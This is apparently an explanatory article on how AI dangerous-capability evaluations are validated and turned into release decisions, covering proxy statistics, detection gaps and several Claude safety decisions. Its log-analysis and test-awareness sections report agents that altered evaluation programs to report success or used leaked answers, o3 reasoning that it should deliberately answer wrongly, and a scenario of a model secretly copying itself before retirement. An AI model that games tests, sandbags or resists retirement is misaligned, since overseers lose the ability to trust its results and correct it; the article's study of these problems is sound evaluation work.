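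### Engineering, judgment and speed

Coding benchmarks predicted the engineering part of research fairly well. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all the programming required, though nearly all of the study's forecasters had expected them to get stuck. The benchmarks were less predictive inside OpenAI, where agents failed three times out of four at writing serving code, which is also software engineering. This may be because serving code has to fit into a large private system and run very efficiently, which a self-contained problem with ready-made tests doesn't require.

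The benchmarks gave almost no indication of the other failures. An automatically graded task gives the agent a target to improve and feedback on its progress, so it doesn't test whether the agent can choose convincing data, recognize that a criticism is fatal, or abandon an approach that isn't working. It also doesn't penalize a misleading write-up if the final score is high. OpenAI's usage data suggest that people still do much of this work, since high-level planning was a minimal fraction of its coding agents' output.

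Fast engineering can speed up research only to the extent that engineering was holding it back. If a share $c$ of the work is coding and AI makes coding $k$ times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

If coding is half of the work, making it eight times as fast makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double research speed. This assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but faster coding may let them replace careful planning with many more experiments. METR researcher Thomas Kwa has published a personal model of how faster coding affects research speed, and notes that others at METR disagree with it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and computing power to be another limit.

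Google DeepMind's statements show how hard it is to infer the speed of AI progress from the amount of work that AI does. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but hadn't significantly accelerated its AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) later quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as saying that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains.

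Both statements could be true if AI's help offset what would otherwise have been a slowdown, or if most of the benefit came after the period covered by the index. The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend. In September, OpenAI had said that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, but it described this as a broad internal impression and warned that the overall pace probably wouldn't rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments. A trial that assigned similar research teams to work with or without AI would give a clearer answer, but researchers who now use agents all day might not agree to give them up.

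## How to check a proxy against a sample

To find out whether a proxy predicts performance on a direct task sample, testers can give both to the same models and compute the correlation. The US military did this with data on more than 15,000 troops, but AI testers may have only a dozen leading models, many of them closely related. Newer models also tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests measure unrelated abilities.

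### Correlation across models

Suppose ten models take a hacking quiz and then attack a simulated network, with these percentage scores (in the same order in both columns).

| | Quiz | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 25, 10, 20, 30, 15 |
| Five newer models | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 55, 70, 60, 50, 65 |

The correlation between quiz and network scores is 0.85 across all ten models but exactly zero within each generation. The quiz separates newer models from older ones but doesn't help rank models of the same age. Labeling each model "older" or "newer" by release date would have predicted the network scores better than the quiz did, with a correlation of 0.94.

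If the trend continues, a tester could still use the quiz to make a rough forecast for next year's models, but the quiz wouldn't help a developer decide which of two new models needs stronger safeguards.

The remedy is to compare models released at about the same time, or to subtract the trend from both sets of scores before correlating them. Both methods make the shortage of models worse. With five models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.88 to 0.88. Models of the same generation also have similar scores, so range restriction lowers the correlation even for a good test.

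A stricter check is to predict the score of a model that had no part in building the proxy. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions from ordinary benchmarks to predict how 14 models would score on four expensive benchmarks for agents. For each model, they chose the questions and fitted the prediction using only the other 13, then predicted the left-out model's score. The average error was 3.8 percentage points and the average rank correlation was 0.81, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agent benchmarks.

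Those figures are impressive but probably overstate how accurate the predictions are. Eleven of the 14 models had another model from the same family in the set (three were versions of Claude, for example), so leaving out one model rarely removed its whole family. A small error can also just mean that the models' scores were close together. On SWE-bench Verified, the error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was 0.67.

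Many of the questions that best predicted SWE-bench Verified were about images, although the benchmark involves only text and code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the simple coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguished between them. The image questions are purely a sign, like the block test that Cronbach and Meehl described. A developer that neglected images could build a model that programs very well but does badly on this proxy. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from the ones they used, and they recommend updating the set of models periodically.

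### The general factor

Scores on most benchmarks rise together, so a test labeled "hazardous biology" may mostly measure how capable a model is overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed this correlation between benchmarks for an earlier generation of models. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks into the weighted sum that varied most from model to model. This sum, a measure of general capability, captured about 71% of the variation in the scores.

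It correlated 0.88 with hazardous biology knowledge as measured by WMDP, 0.81 with chemistry and 0.86 with computer security. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they counted a lower WMDP score as better. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing.

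Newer studies find the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also finds a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, so testers shouldn't assume that every pair of benchmarks is correlated.

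Part of the general factor may reflect the upward trend in scores over time. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 public leaderboard. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation between entries on that factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the true effect could be zero or very large.

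The result also depends on what counts as one model, because the leaderboard lists some models several times at different effort settings. With one entry per model, the drop was 24 points instead of 15. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) made a similar adjustment for model size on another leaderboard. According to Zhu, this adjustment lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Benchmark scores therefore seem to be correlated for reasons beyond date and size.

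A hazard benchmark is worth running if it improves on a prediction from general capability, the incremental validity that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* asks for. One way to measure this is the partial correlation, which shows how far two scores move together among models of equal general capability $g$:

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose a hacking quiz correlates 0.70 with success on a simulated network. Suppose also that general capability correlates 0.86 with the quiz, as it did with WMDP's security questions, and 0.80 with success on the network. After controlling for general capability, the partial correlation between the quiz and network success is only 0.04, so the quiz would add almost nothing to a general capability score that testers already have.

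Most benchmarks probably add a little information. When Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional work from the other benchmarks, a plain average explained 77% of the variance and a three-factor summary explained 81%, though the three-factor summary had no advantage with another family of prediction methods. A specialized test matters most for a model that departs from the usual pattern, perhaps because its developer removed virology papers from the training data or trained it heavily on hacking. But a correlation computed across ordinary models is a poor guide to how well the test works on such a model.

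### From steps to whole tasks

Testers sometimes score a model on single steps and use those scores to estimate how often it would complete a whole task. If a task has $n$ necessary steps, and the model succeeds at each independently with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. The Last Ones has 32 steps, for which the formula gives the following values.

| Success at each step | Whole task, one try per step | Whole task, up to two tries per step |
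|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

Small errors in the step score become large errors in the prediction. A model that solves 95 of 100 puzzles could have a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Over 32 steps, that range gives the model between a 2% and a 59% chance of finishing.

One retry raises a step's success rate from 90% to 99%, because the chance of failing twice is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This holds only if the agent notices its mistake, can try again, and is as likely to succeed on the second attempt as it was on the first.

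Independence between steps matters as much as retries, and a step score alone doesn't show whether steps are independent. Suppose a model averages 95% because it succeeds 98% of the time at each of 31 steps and 2% of the time at the last. It will finish about 1% of the time, far below the 19% in the table. If it instead finds a sound approach and completes every step in 95% of runs, and fails every step in the rest, its average is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of the time.

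In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) checked the formula on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. They work for Postman, which makes tools for this kind of software. The 19 models they tested completed 93% of the individual tasks. On 20-task chains, the models' success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the corresponding single-task rates.

Some of that gap may come from how the chains work. The grader checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Successful runs typically needed just 14 actions for 20 nominal tasks, so agents could evidently skip or combine some steps. After Wan and colleagues set aside the chains that no model passed, 77% of the failing runs had done all the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the final answer, so accumulated errors were often not the cause of failure.

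Similar reasoning applies to long tasks that nobody has divided into steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for every minute a human would need to do the task. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate, for example from 80% to 64%. Later analyses seemed to show that the risk falls as a task goes on, and Ord accepted this in 2026, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

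Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't support either conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure in each hour and the other half have a 90% risk. In the first hour, half of all attempts fail. The attempts that survive are mostly on the lower-risk tasks, so only 18% of them fail in the second hour. The risk appears to drop sharply even though it is constant within every task.

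Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. In METR's data, the model always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Faults that affect every run launched together could explain some of the difference. But the result suggests that a model can either do a particular task or can't, more often than an average success rate implies.

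An average success rate doesn't show how much retries would help a model. A model with a 50% chance of success on each try at every task would solve about 97% of the tasks if it had five tries at each. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest would still solve only 50%. Testers should therefore report results for each task, because these two models have the same average but pose different dangers.

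### What a failed sample can exclude

If a model's true success rate is $q$ and its attempts are independent, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that $n$ failures leave open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
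| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

(The two-sided intervals quoted for other results are slightly wider, and would put the limit for ten attempts at 31%.)

Testers often give a model ten attempts at a task. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, describes giving the model ten attempts at each challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt. If the model failed all ten attempts at a challenge, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, an attacker who also made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The failures also would not show what the model could do in an hour.

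The formula gives too low a limit when attempts resemble one another. Wan and colleagues found some chains that none of their 19 models passed in five attempts each. If those 95 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 3%. But one model's five attempts may all fail for the same reason, and counting each model once raises the limit to 15%. The 19 models also came from only about seven separate training efforts, and counting each effort once raises the limit to 35%.

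More attempts reduce this uncertainty, but only for the tools and prompting that the testers used.

### Safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks

When testers are not allowed to run a dangerous task, they have to argue that a harmless one is similar enough. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring that similarity. In the paper's example, experts rate every task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the chemistry or biology it requires, the materials it needs and how easily someone could detect it. A formula combines the ratings into one similarity score for each pair of tasks.

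Researchers would then measure how much AI helps people with many pairs of harmless tasks, and find out how similar two tasks must be before results on one predict results on the other. The suggested standard is an out-of-sample $R^2$ above 0.25, where

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a result the researchers did not use to fit the prediction, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted value, and $\bar{y}$ is the average result. An $R^2$ of 0.25 means the prediction has 25% less squared error than guessing the average. That requires a correlation of at least 0.5. The appendix sets a much lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.06.

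No data support the proposal yet. Vaccaro and colleagues work through a biosecurity example in which a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid, but they assumed the numbers used to calculate this. With the same numbers, two tasks with no similarity would have a 68% chance. They say the real values would have to come from experiments.

The harder problem is that the validation study would use only pairs of safe tasks. In the worked example, the proxy and the dangerous task have similar ratings for knowledge and skill but differ widely in how detectable, reversible and far-reaching they are. Those differences make the proxy safe to run, so the dangerous task is likely to fall outside the range where anyone has checked the predictions. The method would still be better than calling two tasks similar without saying how, because other experts could dispute a particular rating.

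Vaccaro and colleagues also want to predict uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, and to run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a threshold. This would save months if it worked. But their review lists only nine public evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. Most are small or poorly documented, and only one has available data. A regression with nine freely fitted coefficients can fit nine results exactly even if it has no predictive value.

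### Gaps in a set of tests

A developer usually runs many tests and needs to know whether the whole set would catch a model that has become dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and estimate how dangerous a model is by the highest level that any test detects. The estimate is a lower bound, because tests can miss a capability but are assumed to produce no false positives.

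Each part of the scale has a detection rate, $r$, which is higher where there are more or better tests. For a model whose true level is $y$, the probability that the tests detect nothing above level $x$ is

$$\exp\left(-\int_x^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the dangerous level is 5, and a model has reached 10. With a detection rate of 0.5 everywhere, the chance of missing the danger is $e^{-0.5 \times 5}$, or 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because the testers have few tests there, the chance rises to 41%. If the dangerous level is also 8 instead of 5, beyond the well-tested range, the chance is 82%.

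A developer with dozens of easy proxies and few hard samples is in that last position. Adding another easy quiz wouldn't help, because the tests lack sensitivity only at higher levels of danger. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests slightly above the level models seem to have reached and tests of much more severe danger. The first kind keeps the estimate current, and the second limits how late a warning can come.

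These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the detection rates of real tests. The mathematical model also treats danger as one quantity, although Kimi K3 failed at one kind of hacking and sometimes succeeded at another. And real tests do indicate capabilities that AI systems lack.

### Errors in the samples themselves

A sample can overstate or understate a capability, and a bad sample can make a good proxy look bad. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples that evaluators found by reading logs, the records of what an agent saw, did and wrote at each step.

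Some scores were too high because agents found the answers to hacking puzzles on blogs, looked up a later version of the code they were supposed to repair, or changed the evaluation program so that it reported success. Other scores were too low. Many agents failed because a tool did not work or the grader rejected acceptable answers, and graders often counted refusals as inability. One scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

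Kirgis and colleagues checked τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, for errors. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did relatively worse. They had language models judge whether the grading was right, and checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks solved in all five attempts, across 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

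Some increase was inevitable, because they had searched for flaws among the tasks with the lowest scores. The two averages imply that agents solved the removed tasks in all five attempts only about 2% of the time. The low rate alone can't show whether those tasks were faulty or just hard, so the conclusion depends on the manual check.

These errors also affect comparisons between proxies and samples. Random grading mistakes lower the correlation between two tests. Leaked answers can raise it if the same models have seen the answers to both, and the proxy will then seem to predict a capability when it is measuring exposure to the answers. Evaluators can read logs to find out which happened. Language models can do most of the reading, but evaluators need to check the models' judgments against those of people. Evaluators also can't find a shortcut that the log didn't record.

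### Recognized tests and stated answers

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case it considered doing badly and then answered honestly. The final answer alone would not have revealed the reasoning in either case, and a model that doesn't write its reasoning down leaves no record of it.

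A model can recognize realistic samples as tests, just as it can quizzes. For example, a simulated computer network may give itself away if it has no employees and a conveniently planted weakness. If the model holds back on both the proxy and the sample, both results will be too low but will agree, so a high correlation doesn't rule out this problem. An unusually large gap between the two results is a reason to read the logs.

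A model's quiz answers probably differ most from its real conduct when testers ask how it would behave, which is a question about its propensities (what it tends to do) rather than its capabilities (what it can do). *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticizes tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask for a choice. In the paper's example, a model reads that its developer will retire it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation would have to piece the facts together from emails, chat messages and files, without a list of options. It would act through tools over many steps, and each result would affect what it did next.

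In some experiments, models that refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, without any trick to get around their safeguards. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agent tasks. Models also often change their answers when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. If a model gives two different answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one must be wrong.

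This is good evidence against treating a model's refusal in chat as a sign that it would refuse as an agent. It is weaker evidence that questionnaires have no predictive value, because a test can overstate how safely every model behaves and still rank the models correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say the question is still an open empirical one. To settle it, researchers could give many models of similar age both a questionnaire and agent tasks that recreate the same situations, then check whether the models that give safer answers also act more safely.

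## How developers and regulators turn test results into decisions

A developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release to decide what safeguards the model needs. For years, developers could argue that a model was probably not dangerous because it had done badly on the tests. That argument weakened as models began to pass, and no equally simple argument has replaced it.

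### The rule-out argument

The argument from failure has four premises:

1. The proxy is easier than the dangerous task.
2. Any system that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy.
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability.
4. The model failed the proxy.

If all four hold, the model can't do the dangerous task.

A system that fails a proxy easier than the dangerous task may still be able to do the dangerous task, because it may not need the skill the proxy tests. The ARTEMIS agent had trouble with graphical controls that most office workers can handle, but it still broke into a server on the university network. A tester who had used a graphical task to rule out a break-in would have been wrong. An easier proxy can still give the developer a chance to prepare, because models should pass it some time before they become dangerous, whereas a proxy as hard as the dangerous task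 gives no warning.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to show that a proxy is necessary when the danger is human misuse, provided that the testers understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to show this for an AI system acting on its own, because it might take a route that no human would. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network despite scoring zero on browser flaws, which gives some support to this worry.

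Testers can also more easily show that they have elicited enough of a model's ability when the risk is misuse by people. They can fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If testers still fail, ordinary users will probably fail too. Testers lose this advantage once anyone can download the model or a thief has a copy. When the risk is an AI system acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of its ability, and the model might deliberately underperform.

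Even the claim that the model failed needs careful interpretation, since ten failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 26%. The argument also covers only one danger, so to call a model safe, a developer has to repeat it for every route to serious harm, including any the testers haven't thought of.

Predicting the next model's abilities requires still more assumptions. Developers look for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add safeguards when a precursor appears. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is wide enough for a test to fall within it. The gap can be narrow. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released within months of it, succeeded in every run it completed.

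Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop development when a developer can't justify such assumptions with very high confidence. They also think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule might halt most work on leading models. Barnett and Thiergart would probably accept that result, though some readers will see it as an objection to the rule. They also want developers to publish the assumptions and let outside experts review them, which is useful even to someone who rejects the halt.

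### What a pass shows

A model that passes a necessary proxy has met one condition for being dangerous but may not meet the others. Pilots need to be able to read an altimeter to land an airliner, for example, but most people who can read one couldn't land the plane.

The value of a pass depends on how often harmless models also pass. Suppose testers start with a 20% suspicion that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the proxy 95% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. If $D$ means that the model is dangerous, $H$ that it is harmless and $F$ that it fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a failing model is dangerous:

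$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F \mid D)\,P(D) + P(F \mid H)\,P(H)} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 1.5\%$$

Now suppose that models improve until harmless ones also pass 95% of the time.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Harmless models pass 20% of the time | Harmless models pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure | 1.5% | 20% |
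| After a pass | 54% | 20% |

With the saturated test, the testers end where they started, whatever the result. They have lost the reassurance that a failure used to give them, but the pass has not given them evidence of a threat either. (Their starting suspicion may reasonably be higher for a more capable model, but that comes from other evidence.)

Epoch AI likewise concluded in June 2025 that poor scores on biology benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while high scores are highly ambiguous. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the wider problem an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

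### Company frameworks and the European code

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses easy-to-run tests to decide when to run more demanding ones. The first tests, called "scalable evaluations", are automated proxies. For each one, OpenAI sets an indicator threshold in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI then checks that sign through "deep dives", which provide more direct evidence, such as expert red teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful help from the model), outside assessments or laboratory studies.

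This arrangement saves money as long as models still score differently on the cheap tests. If every new model scored near the top of a quiz, each would need an in-depth evaluation, and a proxy that missed a danger would never trigger one. The more direct tests also need thresholds, which OpenAI had not yet set for GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated laboratory project.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets their alert thresholds low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. These thresholds depend on a forecast of how much models will improve between rounds, an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart consider unjustified.

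Anthropic defines its thresholds by what people could achieve with a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report on that release, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. For AI research, the company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI, and for a model that comes close to replacing its research staff.

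A quiz score can't directly show that a model has crossed a capability threshold of this kind. Anthropic combines automated tests with red teaming, uplift trials and outside assessments, then makes a judgment. It may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on an earlier system card, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) list further changes to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research. Anyone comparing decisions over time therefore has to check whether a difference comes from the model or from a changed threshold.

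The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree that their tests will have internal validity, meaning that a result is not an artifact of a flawed test, and external validity, meaning that it can stand in for the model's behavior outside the test. The results must also be reproducible, and elicitation must match what realistic attackers could manage. But the Code sets no minimum correlation between a proxy's results and any other measure, so a developer can argue that a proxy resembles the danger without running the kind of comparison that the US military ran on its entrance test.

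### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. It did not conclude that Opus 4 could do this. According to Epoch AI, the company called the step precautionary and provisional, and wrote that clearly ruling out the risk was "not possible".

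Anthropic's *System card* for Opus 4 covers a wide range of biology tests, including question sets, longer virology tasks, red teaming and small uplift trials. In the uplift trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a model without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high.

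Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk. Epoch AI noticed that five times the internet group's average of 25% is 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the rubric or the range of possible scores, but if scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached that threshold. A ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the internet group had averaged 12.5%, the same plans by the Opus 4 group would have counted as a fivefold improvement, although the model would have been no more dangerous.

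A written plan is a sample of someone's planning but only a proxy for their ability to carry it out. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a trial based on written plans translates into the real world, and that it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. It had also funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

The later laboratory trial with 153 novices, who could use Opus 4 among other models, found no significant improvement on its main measure. This does not show that the safeguards were a mistake, because the trial could not exclude a doubling of success and Anthropic had to decide months before the result was available. Epoch AI judged the decision largely justified, even though it thought the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. These two views are consistent if a developer must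 show that the danger is absent before it relaxes its safeguards.

### Eight developers' biology tests

Epoch AI came to that view after reviewing what eight leading developers had published about their biology testing. Question benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The other tests were potentially more informative, but the developers described them so briefly that outsiders could not tell what the results meant. Secrecy about hazardous details explains some of this brevity, but not why a developer would leave out the range of possible scores or the effort it put into elicitation.

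Anthropic reported ten biology tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI knew of no published biology tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies rarely ran their private tests on one another's models. As a result, nobody could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, though Epoch AI considered it broadly as capable as Opus 4.

Companies have an incentive not to test thoroughly, because they may find that they can't rule out a danger and have to add safeguards that annoy their customers. Epoch AI suggests giving more weight to outside testers, such as government institutes, SecureBio and RAND. However, outsiders often lack access to a model before its release, and the review found that they tested less often than companies released models.

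Skeptics of the danger raised two objections that the published tests did not answer. They argued that making a weapon takes hands-on skill, and that it requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Epoch AI thought both objections had some force but were not decisive, partly because many people already have access to laboratories.

### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026

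By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having reached CB-1, so it had to decide whether each new one had reached CB-2. For Opus 5.5, it relied heavily on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier.

Mythos 5.1 had passed most of the automated tests for CB-1. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic's threshold for VCT is the expert average, and the model scored 0.58, far above it. Differences between recent models on VCT mean little, because a change in the test software can reverse their order. Claude Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on an updated version of the software, but lost by 0.56 to 0.59 on the old one.

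In a third test, the model must design DNA fragments that would evade the screening of DNA orders. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten targets, which seems reassuring. But Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores are meaningful proxies for whether a design would work. The automatic grader can reject valid approaches and accept designs that would fail. Dropping the test is sensible, but it also removes one of the few automated tests that the model still appeared to fail.

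For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on experts, who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Ratings that differ this much among three people are too inconsistent to show a small change from one model to the next, though a jump to 4 by the whole panel would be obvious.

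Another exercise came closer to a task sample. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This result is directly relevant to CB-2, which concerns whether AI can make up for missing specialists.

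Five teams are too few to answer that question. If all five were equally good, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model helped. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but the software developers in METR's study were badly wrong about how much AI had helped them.

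Anthropic based its decision on the kinds of mistakes Mythos 5.1 made. The model had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and presented some guesses as reliable figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it usually caught the errors, while others carried them forward. The model doesn't replace a specialist, because only a specialist can catch its mistakes. These mistakes are better evidence than the average ratings because they show what the model lacks.

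Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and kept the expanded biological safeguards it used for recent models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

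Comparing each model with the last takes little effort and is reasonable when the two are close. But small differences add up, so the fifth model in a series of modest improvements may be far more capable than the first. Testers can guard against this by repeating the full set of human exercises at intervals and comparing the results with a fixed standard, but that takes much more effort. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR pointed out that the decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

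### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

Anthropic released its next model on November 9 in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the public version, with strong biology and hacking safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 as the same model with fewer restrictions, available by application to organizations doing beneficial research. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

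Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main biology results. In a new round of 16-hour exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated report came from a team of specialists. The model still overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

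The estimated time saved nearly doubled in two months, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic had good reason to give feasibility more weight. It is closer to what CB-2 describes, because a team would have to complete a project, and the time estimates are graders' guesses about work that nobody did.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. He describes the process as gathering data and then going by "vibes". He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

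His doubt is mainly about elicitation. The exercises could detect a sudden improvement that any competent team would find in two days of using the model. They are much less likely to detect one that depends on a technique nobody has invented yet, because 32 people with 16 hours each can try far less than all the users of a released model can over several months. Monitoring after release, and safeguards that the developer can tighten quickly, address that danger better than more testing before release. Stating the deciding score in advance wouldn't solve the problem, but it would stop a developer from changing the score after seeing the result.

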